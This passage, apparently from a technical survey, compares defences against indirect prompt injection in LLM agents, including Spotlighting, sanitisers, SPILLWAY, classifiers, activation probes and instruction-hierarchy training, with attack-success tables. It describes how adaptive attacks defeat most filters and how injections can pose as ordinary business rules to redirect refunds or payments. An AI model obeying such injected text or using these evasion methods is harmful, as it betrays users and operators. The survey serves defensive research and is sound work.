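These were static tests with a very simple attack, and Hines and colleagues were careful not to overstate their results. They compare Spotlighting to old telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same wire as callers' voices but at different frequencies. The separate frequencies kept voices from accidentally interfering with the controls, but people could still produce the tones deliberately to get free calls. Phone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. Current language models have no such channel, though some developers are trying to train one into them.

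### Spotlighting against attackers who adapt

In a study of 12 defences by Nasr and colleagues, attacks on Spotlighting succeeded about 1% of the time in the static test and more than 95% of the time in the adaptive one.

Shi and colleagues found a smaller gap, mainly because their static attacks were stronger. They used three automated methods to search for text that would make Gemini 2.0 leak a user's passport number through a calendar tool. For the static test, they ran the search against the undefended model, then tried the resulting attacks on the model with Spotlighting. For the adaptive test, they ran the search directly against the model with Spotlighting.

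| Search method | No defence | Spotlighting, static test | Spotlighting, adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 18.0% | 82.4% |
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 13.0% | 64.8% |
| TAP | 100.0% | 75.2% | 82.2% |

Spotlighting still helped here, since every adaptive rate is below the undefended model's rate. But a control that fails two times out of three is too unreliable to depend on.

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind also question why Spotlighting works, which Hines and colleagues had designed as a signal of where text came from. Their version inserts a special token at short, regular intervals in the untrusted text, and their tuning experiments suggested that this helps mainly by breaking up the attack's tokens. If that explanation is right, the adaptive results are less surprising, because a search run against the broken-up text can look for attacks that still work. The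 insertions roughly double the number of tokens in the untrusted text, typically adding 100 to 200.

Other comparisons need care because AgentDojo's built-in version of Spotlighting is delimiting, the variant its inventors advise against. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025), it reduced attack success on GPT-4o only from 58% to 42%, but this is little evidence about datamarking or encoding. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tested datamarking on five small open models, where it cut attack success from 61–86% to 32–51%, even though the attacks were static. The original near-zero results may therefore be partly due to the models or the easy attack.

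Microsoft (2025) still lists Spotlighting among its preventive techniques, as one layer of several. Using it this way seems sensible because datamarking is easy to add and probably stops careless attacks.

### Rewriting the text or extracting what the agent needs

A pipeline can instead give the agent a new version of the text. The simplest way is paraphrasing, in which another model rewords each tool result before the agent reads it. In adaptive tests by Shi and colleagues, two of the search methods succeeded only 31% and 5% of the time against paraphrasing, but TAP succeeded 95% of the time. Paraphrasing is good at destroying strings of odd characters that happen to trigger a model, but it is supposed to preserve meaning, so a malicious instruction written in fluent language can survive it. It also slows the agent down, because the agent has to wait for the paraphrase.

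#### Parsing tool results

Yu and colleagues keep as little as possible of the text a tool returns, because tools tend to return far more than the agent needs. An agent that wants an email address may get a whole contact record, including a comments field where anyone could have written anything.

Their defence has two modules. When the agent calls a tool, the parsing module has a language model specify what data should come back, in what format and within what logical limits. When the result arrives, the model extracts only the data that fits, and the rest never reaches the agent. In the shop, an account lookup might be reduced to a price and a delivery date, leaving out the customer's delivery notes.

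Parsing doesn't help when the agent needs a long passage, such as the ticket itself. In that case, a module first gives the passage to a model and checks whether the model responds with a tool call. If it does, the passage probably contains an instruction, and the model removes the parts that caused the call.

The table shows results on AgentDojo with parsing followed by checking, under the strongest of the three ready-made attacks that Yu and colleagues used. (Their headline averages include runs with no attack at all, which lowers every attack success rate by a quarter.)

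| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, with defence | Utility without attack, no defence | Utility without attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.5% | 0.5% | 61.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.8% | 0.1% | 83.5% | 45.4% |

The excellent security results come with a large loss of utility. With no attacker present, Qwen3-32B failed nearly half of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Yu and colleagues attribute the loss to mistakes during the additional processing, especially by the checking module, which sometimes removes information the task needs. Parsing alone reduced utility less, keeping it at 54.6% with gpt-oss-120b, but 4.5% of attacks succeeded.

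Parsing, like ordinary validation, lets through false values in the right format. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence would miss an attack that leaves the agent's action alone and changes only its details, such as the address to which it sends a payment. They also ran no adaptive tests. The model that does the parsing reads the hostile text too, so it needs testing against an attacker who targets it.

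#### Removing tokens by attention

Zhong and colleagues find the injected words by examining the language model's attention scores, which measure how much weight each token of its response gives to each earlier token. Instructions that the model is following produce different attention patterns from text that it is only processing.

Rennervate lets the model begin its response and records the attention scores from up to the first 32 response tokens. A small classifier uses these scores to label each token of the untrusted text as clean or injected. The system averages the labels over neighbouring tokens to smooth out isolated errors, then deletes the tokens that still look injected so that the model can do its task with the cleaned text. It also reports an attack if more than five flagged tokens occur in a row.

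Across five open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, attacks succeeded 61% to 86% of the time without a defence and at most 0.2% of the time with Rennervate. To measure the loss of quality, Zhong and colleagues had a judge compare responses to the cleaned text with responses to text that had never contained an attack. The judge preferred the responses to the cleaned text 44% to 47% of the time, close to the roughly 50% expected if cleaning did no harm.

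The results were less consistent on tasks the classifier had not seen in training. In one such combination of tasks, 24% of attacks on Llama 3 still succeeded. When the user's task was to correct grammar, the judge preferred the responses to the cleaned text only 2% to 17% of the time, partly because deleting a single wrong word can spoil a correction. The cleaning also left some of the attacker's material in the text after removing the instruction itself.

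Rennervate did better in tests against adaptive attacks than most sanitisers. Two automated attackers that could see only the system's responses succeeded 0% to 2% of the time on four of the models, and 9% and 19% of the time on Llama 3. An attacker with full access to the internals of Llama 2 and of the classifier succeeded in at most 5% of cases. But the two automated attackers were limited to 20 and 70 queries, whereas Nasr and colleagues allowed 800 and the searches by Shi and colleagues used thousands. The injected tasks were also simple, such as answering a trivial question, and no model had tools to misuse.

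The operator also needs the model's attention scores, which commercial model APIs don't normally provide. Zhong and colleagues suggest that operators without these scores run a small open model alongside the main one and use it to clean the text. This assumes that the small model responds to the same injections as the main one.

### Two firewalls, and a complaint about the benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues put a language model on each side of the agent's tools. The tool-input firewall, or Minimizer, checks each tool call before it runs and removes any information the user's task doesn't require. If the shop's agent asked a courier about a parcel and included the customer's phone number and order history, the Minimizer would remove them. The tool-output firewall, or Sanitizer, reads each result together with the user's task and rewrites the result without the suspicious instructions.

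Neither firewall needs any training, and the same Sanitizer prompt served for every model and benchmark. These are the AgentDojo results with GPT-4o:

| Defence | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Both | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0.0% |

The Sanitizer does better alone than with the Minimizer, which often removes details that the tool needs. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that failed more often with the Sanitizer, and attributed only two of them to the Sanitizer and the other seven to the agent's own mistakes. The Sanitizer made the agent pipeline write about 2.7 times as much text, but halved the amount it read.

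On another benchmark, τ-bench, the Sanitizer cut attack success from 56% to zero. The paper's abstract calls this "perfect security", which is somewhat overstated, since 16% of attacks still succeeded on a third benchmark, Agent Security Bench. Bhagwatkar and colleagues say that many of these attacks consisted of calling a harmless tool.

They don't take their own scores at face value either. If a simple prompt gets almost perfect results, they argue, the benchmarks are too easy, and they found several faults in them:

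- AgentDojo sometimes plants its attack text over information that the task requires, such as the amounts on a bill. The agent then fails whether or not it follows the attacker. Some of its scoring programs are also too strict, and fail an agent that sends the right message plus an additional one.
- Agent Security Bench forces the attacker's tools into the set that the agent has chosen, and then counts any use of them as a successful attack. When the agent could choose freely, attack success fell from 74% to 9%.
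- InjecAgent doesn't measure utility at all.

Repairing AgentDojo raised GPT-4o's utility under attack, with no defence, from 61% to 72%. Part of the utility loss that other papers attribute to attacks therefore probably comes from flaws in the benchmark. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that researchers use a repaired AgentDojo and stop using the other two benchmarks, which seems right given the size of these errors.

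They also complain that the attacks are weak, so they built a stronger test in three stages: AgentDojo's existing attacks, more deceptive ones, and attacks from a language model with information about the defence, which revised them up to ten times. In the Slack environment, the Sanitizer stopped every attack in the first stage, but 30% had succeeded by the end. The figure was 75.5% for PromptArmor, a rival defence that uses a language model to find and remove injections.

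Ten revisions is not many, so 30% probably underestimates what a determined attacker could achieve. The Sanitizer is still a language model that reads hostile text, and its task is difficult even without an attack. Hines and colleagues point out that ordinary documents contain plenty of instructions meant for human readers, which a model can follow by accident.

### SPILLWAY: cleaning the text and checking the destination

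SPILLWAY, Lim and colleagues' defence, sanitises inputs with fixed rules rather than a language model. The rules remove forged chat turns, sentences that address the agent about its task, and claims that somebody's payment details have changed. The software logs everything it removes.

A separate check looks at where each action would send something. Tools return some information, such as the sender of an email or the recipient of a past payment, in typed fields, whose kind of content the software declares in advance. Attackers mostly write in free text, such as the body of a message. SPILLWAY allows a payment or an email if the user named the destination or a tool returned it in a typed field. It normally refuses if the destination appears only in free text. If a ticket told the shop's agent to send a refund to a new bank account, the check would refuse the payment, however persuasive the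 ticket was.

This rule alone would block some legitimate work, such as sending a report to an address in the meeting notes. A few fixed exceptions cover common cases, and a local language model can allow some of the actions that would still be blocked. Actions whose destination was in the text the sanitiser removed are never sent to the model for approval.

Lim and colleagues ran SPILLWAY on three models in AgentDojo's four environments. On average, the standard attack's success rate fell from 30.5% to zero. Utility fell from 54.0% to 52.2% without an attack and rose from 41.7% to 47.4% under attack. SPILLWAY added less than one model call and less than half a second per task. It also stopped all 665 attacks with forged chat turns.

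A test of the separate parts with Qwen3-8B showed that the destination check held attack success at zero even without the sanitiser. Adding the sanitiser raised utility under attack by about ten percentage points in the Slack and Travel environments, because an agent that never reads the injected instruction doesn't waste effort on it. The sanitiser did matter for security once the local model could overrule refusals. Without the sanitiser, that model approved a transfer to the attacker's account when the user had asked the agent to pay a bill.

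The utility figures probably overstate how well the sanitiser works, because one of its rules in effect deny-lists the template of AgentDojo's standard attack, which real attackers have no reason to use. The destination check doesn't have this problem, since rewording a ticket doesn't move an account number into a typed field.

Nobody has yet published an attack tuned against SPILLWAY. Lim and colleagues replayed attacks from two automated attackers built by other researchers. One set succeeded in 57% of cases against the undefended agent and 0.6% against SPILLWAY. The other set, which its makers had tuned against a different defence, never succeeded against SPILLWAY, though Lim and colleagues had used four of its 389 cases while writing their rules. Two further sets that they had held back succeeded in 1.4% and 0% of cases. The results are encouraging, but replays are a fairly easy test,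 because Jain and colleagues found that attacks recorded against one model mostly fail against another.

SPILLWAY also needs someone to declare which tools send things and which of their fields hold destinations. Its guarantee covers only destinations, not false information in the agent's answer or planted text in a message to the right person. In the shop, an undeserved refund to the customer's own card would probably go through, because the card on the order is a legitimate destination.

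## Detecting injected instructions before the model acts on them

In the shop, a detector would check the ticket, then the account record, then whatever the courier's website returns, each time before the agent acts on the text. If the detector flags any text, the pipeline can stop the run, delete the text, send it to a slower check or hand the ticket to a clerk.

Most detectors calculate a score and flag the text if the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold catches more injections but also flags more text from honest customers. Some detectors analyse the text itself, while others measure its effect on a language model.

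### Small trained classifiers

The detectors that use the least compute are small language models fine-tuned to classify text as harmless or malicious, such as Meta's PromptGuard, Protect AI's detector and PIGuard.

PIGuard's training is the best documented of the three. Li and Liu (2024), who first called it *InjecGuard*, combined 20 public datasets into a training set of 61,089 harmless samples and 15,666 injections. Public data contained few injections in formats such as CSV files, so they had GPT-4o mini write 435 samples in 17 formats. The classifier reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so the pipeline has to split up long emails.

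Classifiers trained like this tend to rely on words that attackers often use. Protect AI's detector flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning, mainly because of the word "ignore". Li and Liu built NotInject to measure this problem, using 339 harmless sentences that each contain one to three such words.

To correct the trained classifier's bias, Li and Liu first ran every token in the vocabulary through it individually. No single token is an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They then had GPT-4o mini write 1,000 harmless texts containing the flagged tokens, added these to the training data, and retrained the classifier from scratch. False positives on NotInject fell from 36% to 13%.

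| Detector | Attacks caught | False positives, ordinary text | False positives, NotInject | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (2024 version) | 97% | 73% | 99% | 15 ms |
| Protect AI | 49% | 14% | 43% | 16 ms |
| PIGuard | 77% | 14% | 13% | 15 ms |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 79% | 9% | 13% | 7.9 s |

Li and Liu ran these tests themselves and had a product to promote. Even so, PIGuard's 14% false-alarm rate would be far too high for an agent that reads 20 tool results per task, since almost every task would set off a false alarm. The shop's tickets may be easier to classify than the test data, but the shop would need to check that on its own traffic before letting the detector block anything.

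Some other guard models do better on NotInject. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), LLaDA-Guard flagged none of the sentences, while Granite flagged 2% of those with one trigger word and 11% of those with three. In Li and Liu's tests, LlamaGuard 3 flagged only 0.3% of NotInject but caught only 28% of attacks, so a low flag rate on NotInject is not enough by itself.

### Language models as judges

A pipeline can also use a general-purpose language model to check whether the text contains an injection, which needs no training data. The model normally outputs yes or no, so there is no numerical threshold to adjust. The pipeline can also give the model the user's request, which helps when the same sentence would be fine in one task and suspicious in another.

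Weak models are very unreliable at detecting injected instructions. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mistral-7B flagged 89% to 100% of clean texts, depending on the type of text. Current frontier models are much better but still raise many false alarms.

The best recent comparison is *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the AI search company Perplexity and Purdue University. It contains 38,675 pairs of web pages that differ only in whether an injection is present. Most of the injections came from live websites. Chen and colleagues used 29,500 pairs to train their detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, a classifier with 0.8 billion parameters. Training penalises the classifier unless it scores the page with the injection clearly higher than the clean copy, so learning which topics or layouts attackers prefer isn't enough.

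The table shows results on HTML pages. The detection rates are calculated from the accuracy and false-positive rates that Chen and colleagues report.

| Detector | Injections caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra as a judge | 97% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge | 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge | 98% | 66.9% |

BrowseSafe-Guard had the advantage of training on pages from the same collection. Its false-positive rate rose to 7.4% when it read the pages as Markdown. Judges can also fail by refusing to answer, as Claude Fable 5.1 did for more than a quarter of the pages, so an operator has to decide in advance how to interpret a refusal.

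All these detection rates are probably too high for subtle attacks, because of how Chen and colleagues chose the live injections. They started with pages that an existing classifier or a list of text patterns had flagged. They then ran GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash twice each on every page, and kept only the pages that at least four of the six runs classified as containing an injection. The benchmark therefore excludes injections that most of these models would miss.

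One of their findings does support using a separate judge. Some models detected an injection when asked to look for one, but followed the same injection when it appeared during a task.

### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test runs a separate language model on a trivial task with the untrusted text attached. If the model fails the task, it probably followed instructions in the text instead.

In DataSentinel, the job is to repeat a secret key of seven random characters while ignoring the text that follows. If g is the detection model, s the instruction containing the key k, and x the untrusted text, the rule is:

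flag x if k does not appear in g(s + x)

The answer is therefore yes or no, with no score on which to set a threshold. An ordinary model is only moderately good at this, because a model that resists injections will repeat the key even when the text contains an injection. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the version using an ordinary model wrongly flagged up to 10% of clean texts and missed up to 21% of the injections from one automated attack.

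They therefore trained the detection model to be more vulnerable. The training alternates between two steps. First, an automated search looks for injected text that redirects the application's model but still lets the detection model repeat the key. Then the training adjusts the detection model to minimise

β × loss(k, clean text) − loss(k, injected text)

where the loss is high when the model is unlikely to produce the key. A larger β puts more weight on avoiding false alarms. Three rounds on 500 summarising tasks took about three hours on one GPU, at a cost of roughly $0.90.

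DataSentinel wrongly flagged at most 1% of clean texts of any type and missed at most 7% of injections from nine existing attacks. A check took 1.6 seconds, or 0.7 seconds with a smaller model that was nearly as accurate.

Liu and colleagues also ran three types of adaptive attack. The detector generally missed at most 6% of attempts, but it missed 87% when the user's task and the attacker's task were both to judge the sentiment of a text. In that case, the attacker can alter the data so that the model reaches the wrong answer, without introducing a new task. This matters for the shop, where the agent decides on refunds and the attacker wants one.

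### Probes that read the model's activations

When a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations or hidden states. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds up the results (z = w·h + b, where h is the list of numbers), and converts z into a probability that the model has just read an injection. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no delay. Like Rennervate, though, it works only if the operator can access the model's internals.

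In August 2026, Dong, Liu and colleagues trained such probes on eight open models (*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*). The training data came from AgentDojo runs. For one model, GLM-5.2, it consisted of about 25,000 moments when the agent was about to act, and the latest tool result contained an injection in 16% of them. The default threshold was a probability of 0.5.

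They measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked moment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best probe for each model scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on environments, attacks and system instructions that were all absent from its training.

Two months later, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) made those scores look much less impressive. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, they built a detector from seven numbers, such as how far the conversation had gone and how long the latest tool result was. It used neither the model's activations nor the meaning of the text, yet it scored 0.91 to 0.98 on the same kind of test. Injections in AgentDojo arrive at predictable moments and make tool results longer, so a probe can score well by detecting those patterns.

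They then compared each attack with harmless text at the same point in the same task. They also trained a new probe with examples of this kind added to its data. The table gives the median share flagged across six models at the default threshold.

| Text at that point | Standard probe, familiar applications | Retrained probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | Retrained probe, new applications |
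|---|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice in the attack's format | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack in plain text | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The standard probe flags nearly everything at these points, whether or not it is an attack. Retraining eliminates most of these false alarms in familiar applications, but in new ones the retrained probe misses many attacks.

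The threshold matters about as much as the training. Kale and Vishwanath also tried a threshold that flagged only 1% of the normal tool results in the training applications. In familiar applications, the retrained probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent at this threshold, and the standard probe caught 79%. When they instead set the threshold using a new application's own traffic, the standard probe caught 87% and the retrained probe caught 74%. An operator who leaves a probe's threshold at 0.5 is therefore using one of the worst available settings.

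Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, found that detection scores varied with the model and with whether the attack had worked, which is another reason to distrust a single headline score. They adapted five activation-based methods to the same data and two new models. Dong and colleagues' probe scored 0.84 on one model and 0.68 on the other. Another method, PIShield, scored 0.90 on one model for attacks that had failed but only 0.64 for attacks that had worked. Attention Tracker, which measures whether the model's attention has moved away from the user's instruction, did better on successful attacks, scoring 0.95. Operators mostly care about successful attacks, so an average over all attacks can make a detector look better or worse than it is.

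### What happens when attackers adapt to the detector

Most of these error rates come from tests with fixed attacks. When Nasr and colleagues let an automated attacker adapt, the four filters they tested performed far worse. The table gives the filters' results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. Model Armor is Google's commercial filter.

| Detector | Attack success, static test | Attack success, adaptive test | Utility without attack |
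|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

PIGuard held up best, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it as without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would stay this robust if an operator tuned it to an acceptable false-positive rate. PromptGuard had little effect on either utility or the attacks. Model Armor seems to offer the worst trade-off here, since it reduced utility by 15 percentage points and stopped almost none of the static attacks.

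Adaptive attacks mostly had lower success rates against GPT-5 Mini, which is harder to attack even without a detector. The rate was 49% with PIGuard and 56% with Model Armor, while PromptGuard left it unchanged at 75%.

DataSentinel did no better when Nasr and colleagues tested it. They trained an attacking model to make an application detect spam when its assigned task was sentiment analysis, and vice versa. The attack evaded the detector in every case, and the application did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. The successful text redefined the assigned task instead of telling the model to abandon it, so the detection model had no obvious conflicting instruction to follow.

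There is little evidence that detectors from 2026 are any sturdier. Dong and colleagues report that their probes scored 0.96 or higher against two adaptive attacks, but the search behind the stronger attack rewarded text for fooling the agent, not for escaping the probe. Some of Gupta and Tembey's attacks had the same limitation. Kale and Vishwanath did not test adaptive attacks, and they cite earlier work in which attackers optimised text so that a model's activations looked harmless. Chen and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded 79% of the time on average, but that figure is for attacks on agents and does not measure how well BrowseSafe-Guard would resist.

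*Seven Cross-Domain Techniques for Prompt Injection Detection* (2026) describes a preliminary trial of a detector from the open-source package prompt-shield, the only test that year aimed specifically at a new detector. Detection fell from 19 of 20 attacks to none once the attacker adapted. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the earlier ones.

### When an injection reads like ordinary business

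Better training can remove a detector's bias towards the word "ignore", but it can't do much about an injection that looks like legitimate text. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attacks were not obviously harmful and did not clearly try to override the user. Some read like a note about company policy.

A detector that reads only the text cannot distinguish a legitimate instruction from an injected one if their wording is identical. For example, a courier's tracking page might state that the sender must confirm a delivery address before the courier will release a damaged parcel. This could be a real rule or an attempt to extract the customer's address. The detector would give both the same score, so any threshold strict enough to block the attack would also block the real rule.

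Kale and Vishwanath define an injection as text that directs the agent to do something other than what its user requested, so whether a text counts as one depends partly on the request. A judge that is given the request has a better chance of classifying the text correctly than a small classifier that isn't, but it still can't verify whether the courier has such a rule. That would require information about who wrote the page and whether the courier has a legitimate reason to ask for the address.

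### Why operators might still want one

Nasr and colleagues do not recommend abandoning detectors, which they consider fairly easy to deploy and useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. In *AgentSys*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) say that detectors also work alongside any model, but that the overhead of checking grows with the amount of text an agent accumulates.

A detector can also slow an attacker down. When Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically took 13 attempts to find its first success without a detector and between 21 and 46 with one. The increase is trivial for a program with unlimited attempts, but it could matter if the shop limits each customer to a few tickets a day.

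How much a detector adds depends on the agent's model. A filter that stops only static attacks adds nothing to GPT-5 Mini, which already resisted them all, but it can help a weaker model. Small, cheap models are common in routine work such as sorting tickets, so teams that use one have a fairly strong reason to add such a filter.

False alarms do less harm if a flag doesn't immediately block anything. Pipelines commonly run a fast detector on everything and send only the flagged text to a slower judge. According to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic already runs injection probes on tool results across many of its products. They estimate that at the default threshold, the standard probe would send 315,000 of every million tool results to the slower judge, compared with 74,000 for the retrained probe. At one second each, those checks would take about 88 hours and 21 hours respectively.

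Dong and colleagues instead had the software insert a short warning about injections at the start of the model's reasoning when their probe's score passed 0.5. On a set of difficult AgentDojo cases, this cut attack success on Qwen3.5-27B from 35% to zero, while utility without an attack fell only from 92% to 90%. Inserting the warning at every step was just as secure but reduced utility to 82%. A false alarm adds a few words to the model's reasoning, and the customer doesn't notice it.

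For the shop, a small classifier or probe on incoming tickets is probably worth having if it sends flagged tickets to a clerk and the clerk can keep up. Giving the agent a higher refund limit on tickets that the detector has passed would be a mistake, because a competent attacker will send tickets that pass.

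## Training models to rank system, user and tool text

A ticket that gets past the sanitiser and the detector can do harm only if it changes what the model does. Developers try to prevent that by training their models to follow the operator's instructions over the user's, and both over anything that arrives from a tool. This training adds nothing to the cost of a run, and a shop gets it by choosing a model that has been trained this way.

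### System, user and tool roles

A chat model's input starts out as a list of messages, each labelled with a role. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes the four usual roles. The system message contains the operator's standing instructions and a list of the tools, and the user message contains the request. Model outputs are the model's earlier replies and tool calls, and tool outputs are the results those calls returned. In the shop, the clerk's request is a user message and the account record is a tool output. These roles are different from the access roles that ordinary software enforces when deciding which accounts somebody may open.

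Software then joins the messages into one sequence, with role markers at the boundaries. The markers are also tokens, so they separate the messages only as well as the model has learned to use them. Wallace and colleagues compare a model without suitable training to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges.

Models learn some of the ranking without being deliberately taught it. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that much modern training data consists of conversations with role labels, in which the replies almost always obey the system message. A model that learns this pattern will tend to obey text with a system label.

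The labels therefore have to be right. If the shop's developer pastes the ticket into the clerk's message, the ticket gets the clerk's rank, and training cannot fix that. The mistake is easy to make because the obvious way to build a summarising tool is to write "Summarise the following text" and paste the text underneath. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to put the task and the outside text in separate messages.

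### Standing rules and sandwiching

An operator who can't retrain a model can at least write the ranking into the system instructions. Wallace and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo with a numbered list of priorities. Training worked far better than the list alone, although combining them gave the best results in some tests.

Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. A long tool result can leave the original request thousands of tokens back, so repeating it puts it among the text the model read most recently. This adds only a few tokens per tool call.

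On AgentDojo, Nasr and colleagues found that attacks against sandwiching succeeded about 1% of the time in the static test and more than 95% of the time in the adaptive one. Participants in their competition also beat it 178 times. Sandwiching puts more emphasis on the user's task, which doesn't help much when the injected text is presented as a step in that task.

### OpenAI's instruction hierarchy

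Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI sorted lower-ranked instructions into two kinds. Aligned instructions fit the higher-ranked ones, and the model should follow them. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should reply in Spanish if a customer asks it to. Misaligned instructions oppose the higher-ranked ones or have nothing to do with them. The model should ignore these, or refuse if it can't otherwise proceed.

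"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training a model to follow lower-ranked instructions that are aligned with higher-ranked ones and ignore those that are misaligned. For aligned instructions, the researchers split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across messages of different rank. They trained the model to write the poem as if the whole request had come from the operator. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to respond as if it had never seen them. To make examples of indirect injection, they trained a second model to insert distracting instructions into web search results, then taught the first model to give its original answer anyway.

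The trained GPT-3.5 Turbo was more robust in all the main tests, by up to 63%. It also improved by up to 34% on kinds of attack that the team had deliberately left out of training, including injections through tools other than web browsing. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed. The main drawback was that the model sometimes refused harmless requests. This got noticeably worse on two sets of requests that the team had designed to look suspicious.

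These tests were mostly static and used a model that is now very old, and Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to keep working. For simplicity, they also treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as misaligned. That doesn't suit the shop, because a support ticket is largely a request for the shop to do something, and an agent that ignored every request in a tool result would be useless for tickets.

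### StruQ and SecAlign

OpenAI did not release code for its training method, so the best-documented versions come from academic work. Sizhe Chen of UC Berkeley is the first author of three successive versions.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) uses only two ranks, the prompt and the data. The developer supplies them separately, much as with a parameterised query. A front end joins them with reserved tokens and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data. The team fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on examples of which about half were ordinary. In the rest, any data part also contained an instruction borrowed from another example, sometimes after a fake answer to the real prompt. The correct response always answered the real prompt and ignored the borrowed instruction.

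With StruQ, hand-written attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time, and answer quality hardly changed. An automated attack that uses the model's gradients to choose its wording still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama, down from 97%, and 56% on Mistral, down from 99%. Nasr and colleagues later broke StruQ in every case they tested, mostly with text that imitated system instructions.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, trace StruQ's weakness to its training objective, which rewards the right response but doesn't penalise the wrong one. A language model has so many possible responses that making one more likely has little effect on most of the others. SecAlign therefore trains on triples. In one of the paper's examples:

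- The input is an instruction to write a Python function for a task. The data describes the task, which is to determine whether a number is prime, and ends with a stray question about dinosaurs.
- The wanted response is the function.
- The unwanted response is an answer about dinosaurs.

Nobody has to write or label these by hand, since the unwanted response is simply the correct answer to the example that the stray question came from. For an input x with wanted response w and unwanted response u, the training minimises

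−log σ( β log[π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)] − β log[π(u|x) / π₀(u|x)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a response, π₀ is the same probability for the original model, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the wanted response becomes more likely, and the unwanted one less likely, than under the original model. The comparison with the original model discourages changes unrelated to injection.

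The strongest attack tested succeeded 8% of the time on Llama 3 8B with SecAlign, compared with 45% with StruQ and 97% with no defence. On Mistral 7B, the rates were 1%, 27% and 89%. SecAlign did not reduce the quality of either model's answers. But the attacker only had to make the model print a particular word, and the models had no tools.

### Meta SecAlign, and a shortcut in the training data

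When the researchers applied SecAlign to a larger model and gave it tools, it stopped working as an agent. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, report these results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Measure | No defence | SecAlign | Meta SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, utility without attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo, attack success (static) | 14.7% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
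| Web navigation, utility without attack | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
| Printing a set word, attack success (gradient attack) | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SecAlign's 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo is not evidence that it resists injection, because the agent did almost nothing. SecAlign's training always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the last instruction before the first tool call is the user's request, and the model often gave no response to it.

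Meta SecAlign puts about half of the stray instructions at the beginning of the data instead. It also uses the original model's own answers as the wanted and unwanted responses, so that the model isn't trained to imitate another model's style. The trained model can still work with text that contains instructions. When Chen and colleagues asked it to rephrase commands without carrying them out, it did so correctly 79% of the time, compared with 20% for the original.

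AgentDojo utility rose to 84.5% because the training removed two faults in the Llama model, which had often failed to produce a usable tool call or got stuck in loops. It is unclear why the training fixed these faults. The gain did not carry over to three other models, where utility fell by one to two percentage points. Every AgentDojo run, with or without the training, also used sandwiching, so the drop from 14.7% to 1.9% shows the effect of adding training to a sandwiched prompt.

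In an adaptive test on AgentDojo, Nasr and colleagues raised the attack success rate from 2% to 96%. Chen and colleagues accept that their model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks and write that prompt injection "is not solved". They have released the model for commercial use. Operators who run it can blend its weights with the original model's to trade some security for utility.

### Marking the role of every token

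With role markers alone, the model must infer which message each token belongs to, and a convincing fake marker can mislead it. Some researchers have therefore changed the model so that every token is labelled with its role.

A model first converts each token to a list of numbers, called an embedding. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a second learned list that depends on which of four levels the token came from, so the word "refund" is represented slightly differently in the shop's system prompt than in a ticket. *ASIDE* (2025) instead rotates the embeddings of data tokens and leaves those of instruction tokens unchanged. Models built this way separated instructions from data better than ordinary models, even after standard training with no security examples.

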